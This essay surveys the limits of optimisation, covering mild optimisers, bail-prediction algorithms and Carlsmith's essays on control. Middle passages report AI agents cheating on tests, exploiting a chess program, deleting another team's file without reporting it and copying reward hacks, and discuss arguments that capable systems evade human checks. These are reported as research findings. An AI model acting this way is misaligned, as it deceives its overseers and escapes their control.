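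The obvious alternative to a fixed limit is to proceed gradually and stop when things get worse, as the website's designers could have done. Maier and colleagues reply that capable systems will learn to get round human checks, and that losing control of them would be irreversible. The disagreement is largely about whether clear warnings would come in time for people to act. If they would, monitoring might be enough, with fewer drawbacks than a fixed limit.

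In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine how accurate an objective must be for unlimited optimisation to be safe. They call an objective catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power reduces what people value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method. They then look for catastrophic objectives that still pass a demanding test of similarity to human values.

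In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states. An example of such a world is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Each state has a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits how often the AI and the humans may disagree about that value.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
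| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four states and still causes a crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, and an AI that is wrong about only one of them agrees with people on more than 99.9999% of states but could still cause the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that one error can be enough whenever people regard no state as perfect (a value of exactly 1). If people regard several states as perfect, the AI has to be wrong about all of those and one more to cause the worst outcome, provided that people assign at least three different values in all.

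A second version allows a continuous range of states and ignores small disagreements. In this version, catastrophic objectives exist however strict the test is, because the AI's values can match human ones everywhere except in a narrow region around the worst state, which the AI rates highly.

The third version responds to a criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model covers only objectives that omit something. Here the AI's objective includes everything people care about, but may trade those things off at different rates than people would. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant, with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many terrible meals as it can. When the range of possible outcomes is bounded, this kind of failure can happen if some point on the Pareto front,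 where no feature can rise without another falling, is very bad for people. The fruit-stall customer could face the same problem, since ten apples and no oranges is also on the front.

These theorems show that disastrous objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as not particularly natural. Training may favour simpler objectives, but they doubt that anyone can yet express that tendency as a probability. They suggest quantilizers as one way forward. In the railway example with 20 switches, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick at random from the top-rated 1% of all settings, so its chance of choosing the overrated crash would be at most about 1 in 10,500, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time.

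### Whether a capable system would stay mild

Yudkowsky discussed "mild optimisation" as an open research problem in the mid-2010s, but he came to think that such restraint does not come naturally to a very capable system. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that accepting human correction conflicts with the kind of reasoning that makes a system effective, because almost any goal is easier to achieve without interference. The same argument applies to mildness. An AI that can solve hard problems must be good at getting past obstacles, which training rewards, and a limit on how hard it may try is one more obstacle. Even if the AI respects the limit, it may write a program or design a successor that has none.

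A defender of quantilizers can answer part of this, because building an unrestrained successor is a plan and the bound covers it. If ordinary engineers would build one in a million projects, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. Yudkowsky would then have to argue that nobody knows how to train a powerful system that works like a quantilizer, or that such a system would be too weak to matter. Both are serious worries, but neither shows that mildness is impossible.

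Turner gave another reply in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward and need not produce a system that seeks reward. For example, a child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to like sharing more than praise. Maier and colleagues also hold that trained systems do not satisfy their objectives, but they are much more pessimistic because whatever a system pursues instead may be no better.

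Both sides can cite the behaviour of recent AI agents. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the software once they judged that they could not win within the rules. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

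The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

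| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its plausible range as 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be noise. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models must disregard limits. It is weaker evidence about much more capable systems, and some models may cheat less because they detect that they are being tested.

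Even an agent that cheated in only 0.8% of tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks, although most real tasks probably offer fewer temptations than a scenario designed to detect cheating. Agents' choices are also not always independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An estimate of cheating based on agents working alone could therefore be much too low for a team.

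### How hard, but not where

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would still apply to whatever task someone gave the system. A quantilizer that planned Marta's week by choosing from the weeks people ordinarily live might leave in a dinner with her friends, but it would still rank those weeks by how many Spanish words she remembered. An impact penalty might keep the system from permanently ruining her friendships, but neither method would give it any reason to ask whether Marta wanted a planner.

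A single limit would also suit some tasks badly. In the clinic with 100 doses, the objective is fairly clear and mistakes are easy to see, so a system that picked at random from the good allocations could leave people ill whom the best allocation would have cured. In a criminal court, even a very mild optimiser would be deciding how much punishment a person deserves, and a smaller q would not give the defendant a judge who could be held accountable for the sentence.

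## 2017 to 2026: where prediction and measurement stop working

Judges who set bail face a narrower question than judges who pass sentence. Shortly after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, a decision that should depend mostly on what the defendant would do at home. If better prediction should settle any decision about a person, it should settle this one. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm that learned from past cases.

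### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

The comparison is hard to make because courts learn whether a released defendant skips a hearing or commits a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record, since a judge may have jailed them over something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse.

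Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases more or less at random to judges who differ in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Both see the same mix of people, so the strict judge in effect picks ten more to jail. The algorithm can instead pick ten to jail from the lenient judge's 90. Because all 90 were released, the records show how each of them behaved, and researchers can compare the algorithm's remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing how anyone would have behaved.

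In a simulation of the whole caseload, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. These figures rest on some guesswork, because they involve releasing people whom even lenient judges had jailed. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, although violent crime fell too.

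*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and jail low-risk people facing a serious one.

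Real courts have gained much less than the simulation predicted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine facts about a defendant's age and record. The judge agreed with its recommendation slightly more often when shown it, but made about as many mistakes as without it. The score alone did worse than the judge at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent offence, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many harmless people. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

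*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The few who did better seem to have used extra information well. They were less willing to release defendants whose case files described aggravating circumstances, whereas the others tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted very little. The sample included only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative.

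These findings conflict less than they seem to. A nine-item checklist is much weaker than the algorithm in the simulation, and the Dane County judge may have been unusually good. Recommendations based on the same checklist were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin but more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah, where *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another randomised trial. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, Utah judges imposed cash bail when the recommendation would have been against it. With the score, they did so in 46.1%. Each area uses its own framework to turn scores into recommendations, and that framework reflects local values as well as local risks.

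A recommendation can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in borderline cases. One likely reason is that judges can point to the algorithm's advice if someone they release commits a violent crime.

Even an accurate risk score gives a judge only part of the information needed, because it estimates the risk without bail and not how much bail would reduce it. Suppose Ann has a 40% chance of rearrest without cash bail and a 38% chance with it, while Ben's chances are 25% and 5%. The score ranks Ann as the greater risk, but bail would lower Ben's risk by 20 percentage points and Ann's by only 2. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score that considers what would happen both with and without bail, and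 how good or bad each outcome would be, such as detaining someone who would have done no harm. In their Utah data, this approach substantially changed the conclusions about which policy was best.

### Predicting a child's life

Predicting a teenager's life from childhood records is harder than predicting the next few months of a criminal case. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well anyone could do it through a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. They used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which had interviewed their families at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, along with half of the results from age 15, and asked them to predict the rest, including the children's grades and whether their families had faced eviction or material hardship.

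In all, 160 teams entered. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 means a perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one measured when the child was nine, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

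A defender of machine learning could reply that 4,242 families are very few for so many variables. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024), including Salganik, looked for other explanations by interviewing 40 of the families at length. They distinguish between error caused by having too few families to learn from and error that would remain with any number of families, because surveys miss or mismeasure things that matter. Only better or later measurement would reduce the second kind. For example, a neighbour who starts helping with homework when a child is 12 could change her grades, but no survey at age nine could record that help.

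Denmark has far more data, because its registers record work, income and health for the whole population. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model on records of about six million people, treating each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years. It correctly predicted whether a person had died about 78% of the time, better than the earlier methods they tried.

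That is progress, but it wouldn't justify much on its own. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people in that age range will die within four years, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It flags 156 of the 200 who will die, but also 2,156 who won't, so only about one in 15 people it flags will die. A doctor could reasonably use the list to offer check-ups, which would take a healthy patient an afternoon. A bank that used it to refuse mortgages would turn away about 14 people who would survive for every one who would die.

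### Seven flaws in deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes several problems besides limited accuracy with predictive optimisation, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that trains a model to copy its admissions officers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight in detail for seven recurring flaws.

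One flaw is that what people want to know is usually not what the system predicts, as in these four cases:

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date | Whether to release a defendant, and on what bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
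| ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Whether a patient gets extra care |
| Navigate | Risk of dropping out | Enrolment next autumn, or graduation | Whether to offer a student help |

Healthcare costs are a poor measure of need among people who have trouble getting care. Making ImpactPro better at predicting costs would not fix this, and might make users trust it more.

Better models could reduce some of the other flaws. A model trained in one place may fail in another. One hospital algorithm rated patients with asthma as being at low risk of readmission because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Developers who knew about this could correct for it. It is harder to stop people from changing their behaviour to suit the score. A proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant failed partly because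 it could have discouraged patients from looking after the kidneys they had.

Errors can also fall unequally on two groups, even when a score means the same thing for both. Suppose a system flags people as likely to reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20% of the people it doesn't flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
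| People flagged | 75 | 25 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the system makes errors, its designers can't make every reasonable measure of fairness equal across both groups. Perfect prediction would remove the conflict, but nobody is close to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise research on six American pretrial tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss. If you picked one defendant who would offend and one who wouldn't, the tools would rate the first as the higher risk 64% to 73% of the time.

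The remaining flaws concern what happens after the prediction. A student may be likely to leave because she is struggling or because she is moving to another city, and tutoring would help only in the first case. People also need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one takes time and money that automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many because of incorrect data, and the government resigned over the scandal.

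Wang and colleagues conclude that officials should presume such systems illegitimate until developers show how the systems avoid these flaws. They would be less strict when the stakes are low, such as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. When a college has too few places, they suggest a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, since nobody can predict precisely which of them will do best.

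Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right when a court or welfare office gives people no way to opt out. But the critics measure the flaws mostly against what developers promise, and a system can fall short of those promises and still be better than an overworked official. Judges also use poor proxies and make unequal errors, which are harder to detect because nobody can rerun a judge's decision on the same case. The evidence for the flaws also varies, and for Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, it is partial or circumstantial for all seven. The two sides have since moved closer. Several of the critics joined Imai and others in writing *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between predicting and intervening.

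### Recht's sweet spot

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a broader argument about the limits of calculation in *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026). He traces the belief that computers should make people's choices back to the 1940s, through Dantzig's diets and Meehl's formulas. He doesn't oppose the methods, and his central idea, according to Henry Farrell's review in Programmable Mutter, is that each works best under certain conditions.

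Statistics is unnecessary when a treatment always works, and little help when results vary too wildly to show a pattern. Machine learning likewise suits tasks that are too messy for a programmer to write down the rule, but regular enough for examples to reveal one that lasts. Calculating sales tax doesn't require it, because a programmer can write down the rule. Recht compares machine learning to filling in a missing column of a spreadsheet. An engineer tries many formulas on old rows where the answer is known, and keeps the one that predicts it best.

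The economist Michael Rushton lists Recht's tests for a suitable problem in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*. There should be reason to expect a stable rule that nobody can program directly, plenty of data and computing power, and little harm from a mistake. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence passes every test. Bail decisions clearly fail the last one, since a mistake can lead to a crime or weeks in jail. But judges' mistakes do just as much harm, so high stakes justify testing an algorithm carefully but don't by themselves justify preferring a judge.

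Chip design is Recht's best example of productive optimisation. Engineers simplified the problem by building chips from standard components, then arranged the components using a method called simulated annealing. The computer makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre design. Better layouts produced faster chips, which could run more demanding optimisers, which designed better chips. Dan Davies, in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, thinks this loop helps explain why people in AI expect AI to solve its own problems.

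Recht argues that the method doesn't carry over to societies, because engineers control everything inside a chip, whereas societies contain people. Farrell gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. In such cases, Recht says, "we can't optimize a trade-off".

That combines two separate problems. People are hard to predict, and they disagree about what they want. A town with perfect forecasts of every fire and every hour of play would still have to decide how much fire damage to accept in exchange for more play. But it could use an optimiser to find the cheapest site for each building, and the money saved on the fire station might be enough for a small playground.

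Jeremy Kun, a mathematician who works on compilers, the software that turns code into machine instructions, notes that speed, memory use and power consumption are all easy to measure. Yet compilers rely mostly on rules of thumb, because optimising a whole program at once would take too long (Kun, 2026). So a clear objective isn't enough to make full optimisation worthwhile. Kun also complains that computers are peripheral to much of Recht's book, since people could have made most of the mistakes it describes with pencil and paper. He thinks cases such as predicting reoffending would have supported Recht's argument better.

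Davies has some sympathy for people who reshape problems to suit their tools. If nails are suddenly cheap, a furniture maker who insists on glue may go out of business. But whoever decides what to measure can determine the result while appearing neutral. People sometimes reshape themselves to suit their tools as well. Professional poker players now memorise computer-generated tables, which has probably improved their play, though it is not obvious that it has made anyone's life better.

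### Is it true by definition?

Recht's boldest argument is that tests of AI against people will favour AI in the long run, because a task has to be measurable to appear in a test. If someone can measure why people might do better, he writes, "then we can build machines to outperform people". He thinks nobody can automate a task unless someone can specify the possible actions, the outcomes and how to score them.

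Recht (2025) proves a narrower version in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Take everyone whose file contains the same information, x. Let q_x be the fraction of them for whom some event happens, such as breaking parole. Let S(p, 1) be the score for predicting p when the event happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't. The average score for the group is

q_x·S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x)·S(p, 0).

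Once someone has chosen the scoring rule, the best prediction for the group depends only on q_x, and this formula contains nothing about any individual.

Suppose 30 of 100 parolees with identical files will reoffend, and a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Predicting 50% gives 0.25, and predicting that nobody will reoffend gives 0.30. A psychologist can beat 0.21 only by telling some of these parolees apart, which requires information that isn't in the file. Meehl proposed recording how often psychologists' hunches turn out right, and ignoring them if they don't. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general point that the choice of measure determines the best method.

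By definition, no method can beat the best statistical rule for the same data and the same average score. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone has found that rule, or that last year's rate will hold next year. Recht warns that such rules go out of date quickly. The proof also doesn't cover a person who has information the formula doesn't use, which is how the Dane County judge could beat a risk score.

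Mathematics alone therefore cannot show whether a particular formula beats a particular expert, so each comparison has to be tested. The sociologist Ernest Burgess tested a formula in Illinois in the 1920s that gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again after release, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The formula matched or beat two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions that men would keep their parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions that men would break parole were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%.

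*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists' comparisons of predictions by formulas and clinicians don't show that doctors should have to follow clinical guidelines. In those comparisons, both used the same patient data, but a doctor may know more than a guideline takes into account.

As a forecast about AI, Recht's claim is hard to refute because it has no deadline. Winning at chess was as easy to measure in 1950 as in 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion in a match. In between, a sceptic could have pointed out that people were still better, and an enthusiast could have replied that computers would soon overtake them, but neither could have predicted when from measurability alone.

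Scoring by averages is also a choice. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher who had two rare illnesses, writes in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]* that people mistakenly apply a result about a population to each individual in it. Some clinicians in the 1940s went further and argued that statistics can't guide treatment because every patient is unique. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if this were so, doctors couldn't learn from their past patients either. Hill's reply is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't settle what a doctor owes an individual patient, who may care more about avoiding a small risk of blindness than about living as long as possible.

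Learning from human judgements shows that Recht is wrong if he means someone must spell out an objective before a machine can do a task. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a eulogy good, but people can read two and choose the better one, and developers can train a model on thousands of such choices. But the developers still need a measure, which is now how often the model's work pleases the people who made those choices. A model can score higher on that measure while its eulogies get worse, just as the language models in Gao's experiments raised their proxy scores while their answers deteriorated.

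A model trained to imitate people's decisions can outperform them. In the bail study, a model that predicted the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because it ignored some of the irrelevant details that swayed them from case to case. But copying preserves any bias that the judges share. And if half the judges are strict on principle and half are lenient, a model trained on all of them will learn a compromise that perhaps none of them would defend.

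### Self-driving cars

Recht uses driving as an example of a task at the edge of the sweet spot, because "we don't know how to articulate 'good driver' into a clean statistical outcome". Rushton agrees, and describes slowing down for a deer in a front garden because it might jump into the road. He adds that self-driving cars are still expensive and confined to a few places.

Robotaxis are evidence against treating driving as a fixed limit. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Waymo chose where its cars would operate, so this doesn't show that they could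 cope with a snowy mountain road. But the researchers could compare injuries without a complete definition of a good driver.

Engineers could also make driving easier to automate by changing the roads. Farrell mentions removing human drivers and cyclists, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A city that did this might have fewer crashes, but much of the harm would fall on cyclists, as it did on the villagers when foresters cleared the undergrowth.

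### When nobody agrees on the objective

More data and better models should help with missed hearings, teenagers' grades and driving, but much less with public art. Rushton describes an online discussion in which people wanted to use performance indicators for public art to help choose future works. A city could count visitors or photographs, and a model could learn to predict both. This wouldn't settle an argument between residents who want a memorial to comfort them and those who want it to make them angry.

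An algorithm can help even when people don't agree on everything. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the bail data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, letting an algorithm decide the cases where those judges made such mistakes improved on human decisions alone. Replacing the judges in every case could be better or worse, depending on how people weighed preventing misconduct against keeping defendants out of jail.

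The bail study leaves the same kind of choice. A county could use the algorithm to have up to 24.7% less crime, up to 41.9% fewer people in jail, or some of each. A shopkeeper who has had three burglaries might choose differently from a woman whose brother lost his job while awaiting trial. A more accurate algorithm would give them better options, but they could still disagree about which to choose. Even if it could identify everyone who would offend before trial, people would still have to decide which offences justify jailing someone who hasn't committed them yet.

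## 2024 to 2025: arguments for restraint in shaping the future

Many objections to optimisation are that planners know too little or disagree about what they want. A superintelligence might know far more, and its owners might agree completely. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays from 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people with that much knowledge and power would still have reasons to leave parts of the world alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he worries that some of the reasoning behind it also encourages people to seek total control.

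### From distrust to control

Carlsmith borrows two terms from Chinese philosophy. "Yang" is acting and controlling, and "yin" is receiving and letting go. He describes a line of thought that leads from distrust to ever more yang, with Yudkowsky as his main example. It begins with what he calls "deep atheism" in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. A deep atheist thinks that no God looks after the world, and also refuses to trust nature, in which wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside. Nor does a deep atheist trust intelligence by itself. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess program, which will never decide that it ought to help the meek, however good it gets at chess. Competition is no more trustworthy, because it rewards power and so favours anyone willing to sacrifice something good to get it.

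Most ways of arranging the atoms in a room are neither good nor bad, and very few produce a room with happy people in it. If a deep atheist can't trust anything else to produce good arrangements, someone with the right values has to take charge. But two people who agree about ordinary choices may want very different things once they can rearrange everything. Writers on AI risk usually make this point about machines, but Carlsmith notes that it also applies between people, so you might have to distrust a superintelligent version of your best friend or your mother. Nobody else's values match yours as well as your own do, so the argument gives each person a reason to want control for themselves.

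That last step is weaker than it looks. Suppose Ana and Beth each decide how to divide 100 units of resources between joy and knowledge. Ana gives 51 points to each unit of joy and 49 to each unit of knowledge, and Beth does the reverse. With full control, Ana would spend everything on joy and Beth would spend everything on knowledge, so their ideal worlds have nothing in common. Yet Ana's world is worth 4,900 points to Beth, against 5,100 for her own, so Beth has little reason to fight over the difference. But suppose Beth thought that joy and knowledge were worthless without each other, and scored a world by multiplying the two amounts. She would then give an even split 2,500 points and Ana's world zero. A small difference in values justifies great distrust only when one person would sacrifice something the other considers essential.

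Carlsmith finds the desire for control stated openly in "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is Alexander's name for uncoordinated competition, which can erode things that all the competitors value. His remedy is a "Gardener" who rules the universe on behalf of human values, although he admits that central control risks another Stalin. People have tried smaller versions of this, such as planning an economy, designing a perfect city or fixing a partner, and have often wished afterwards that they had interfered less. Alexander's account also makes it hard to say what is wrong with an AI that wants to take over the world, because its human opponents want to steer the universe too and differ only in the values they would impose.

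An ambitious person may decide not to seek power because someone else would use it better. Carlsmith observes that advanced AI could weaken this reason for restraint. For example, you might want Abraham Lincoln to be president instead of you because he is wiser. But if AI could make you both as wise as you liked, only your values would differ, and you would probably prefer your own.

Yudkowsky does not give in completely to the pressure Carlsmith describes, since coherent extrapolated volition would count everyone's wishes. How much to distrust something also depends partly on evidence. Parents, courts and markets can earn trust by how they behave, and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify the effort of constant vigilance. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, suggests that people often come to distrust the universe through a personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality,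 and that the change is often more in emotional disposition than in intellectual belief.

Control can extend to people who don't exist yet. Robin Hanson has asked whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks never tried to replace us with people more like themselves. C. S. Lewis argued that people who reject objective morality can only be tyrants when they shape the values of later generations. Carlsmith mostly disagrees with Lewis, partly because creating Bob instead of Alice is different from brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob. That distinction helps with decisions about who will exist, but it helps less with an AI tutor, which would shape children who already exist.

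### Reasons to let the rain fall

Carlsmith calls the attitude that resists all this control "green". The name comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose five colours stand for different motives. In his version, white is morality, blue is knowledge, black is power and red is passion. Green covers respect for nature, tradition and limits, and it leans towards yin. One of his examples of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once calmed a mountain and prevented an earthquake, but he lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to ward it off.

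In *On green*, Carlsmith considers how people who favour the other colours would explain such restraint. They might attribute it to ignorance. Ogion may not know which farms need the rain, just as the Saxon foresters did not know what the old woodland did for the soil. Ignorance is a good reason for most planners to hold back today, but it would weaken as an AI's forecasts improved.

Or Ogion may be respecting other people's rights. If he sends the rain away, he may ruin a neighbour's harvest. Better knowledge doesn't remove this reason for restraint, since he would then know exactly whom he was harming. But other people's rights give him no reason to get wet when the rain is falling only on him.

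The remaining explanation for restraint is weakness. It is sensible to accept what one can't change, and people who try to build a perpetual motion machine are wasting their effort. But Ogion can change the weather, so this explanation doesn't apply to him, and it would apply to fewer things as technology improved.

Suppose Ogion knows where the rain would go and could move it effortlessly without harming anyone. Carlsmith thinks Ogion might still have reasons to let it fall. The reason Carlsmith cares about most is attunement, a receptivity to what things mean that goes beyond knowing facts about them. A doctor may know everything in a patient's file and still fail to notice that she is frightened. Carlsmith thinks people learn what is worth wanting largely by looking at what is around them, and someone who changes everything on sight may not look for long enough. He allows that attunement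 may be a mixture of knowledge and passion, in which case a wise enough optimiser could have it too.

Another reason is respect. Carlsmith thinks it would be wrong to casually cut down an ancient redwood for timber. The forest might contain the secret of a new vaccine, other people might love the tree, animals might depend on it, or the tree itself might have rights, but none of these is what he has in mind when he stands in front of one. Similarly, the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have some reason not to replace All Souls, his Oxford college, even with something better, because it already exists and is valuable. Stronger reasons could outweigh that one, such as the city badly needing the site for a hospital.

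Carlsmith is unsure about respect. He notices that his own feelings favour living things that are large, old and impressive. People also cannot simply defer to nature, because everything they might do, including making polystyrene, is part of nature. Protecting the last two northern white rhinos, both female, takes much human effort and arguably resists nature.

His remaining reason is the joy people take in things they don't fully control, such as a friend, a dance partner, a wave or a scientific discovery. An optimiser could try to supply this joy by producing surprises like any other good. That might work for surfers, many of whom enjoy artificial waves because they don't much mind what made them. It works less well for friendship, since part of what people want from a friend is somebody else's opinion. An optimiser can provide that only by leaving somebody else free to form one, so the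 limit on control is part of the good itself. This reason would still hold however much knowledge or power increased, but it covers much less of life than green does, and it gives no grounds for protecting the redwood if nobody visits it.

### When balance is an excuse

Yudkowsky had attacked the wizards' philosophy in *The Sword of Good*, a 2009 story that echoes Le Guin's language. A wizard warns the hero, Hirou, that the Lord of Dark will cast a spell to destroy the Equilibrium of the world and put everything under a single will. When Hirou meets the Lord of Dark, he hears that some people live in castles while others starve in huts, that plague sweeps the land in some years, and that the wizards could help but talk about equilibrium only when they "don't want to bother". Hirou changes sides and kills the wizard, because the spell requires a wizard's death. He holds out a magic sword that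 kills anyone whose intentions are bad. The Lord of Dark touches it, survives, and remakes the world.

The speech is a fair answer to anyone who could stop a plague but lets it run for the sake of harmony, but it doesn't justify the ending. Carlsmith objects that Hirou kills on request without asking whether there is another way, then gives unlimited power to someone who answers to nobody, because that person has good intentions. The sword can't detect mistakes. A kind ruler who had misunderstood the spell would pass the test and might still ruin everything. Yudkowsky had warned AI designers about this error in 2004. The wizards could have fed the hungry and treated the sick without anyone ruling the universe. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to distrust the ending.

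Carlsmith also concedes a lot to the Lord of Dark. He grants that green often encourages passivity, and that if curing death interferes too much with nature, it isn't clear why curing cancer doesn't. Le Guin could barely hope for even a society that had a modest standard of living and didn't destroy itself or its neighbours, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim far higher. In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay of the series, Carlsmith (2024) insists that some bad things are simply bad and that it can be right to destroy them, as with smallpox, cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers. He recalls that while he was writing the series, something reminded him how much people suffer, and he lost his taste for what he had been writing about yin. His best guess is that much of the value of a good future lies in radical change.

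Carlsmith treats green as a corrective and offers no rule for telling what to accept, like rain, from what to fight, like cancer. In practice the people affected can often tell. A patient with cancer usually wants it gone, and curing her takes nothing from anyone else. Curing her against her will would be different, because it is her body.

### Other people's gardens

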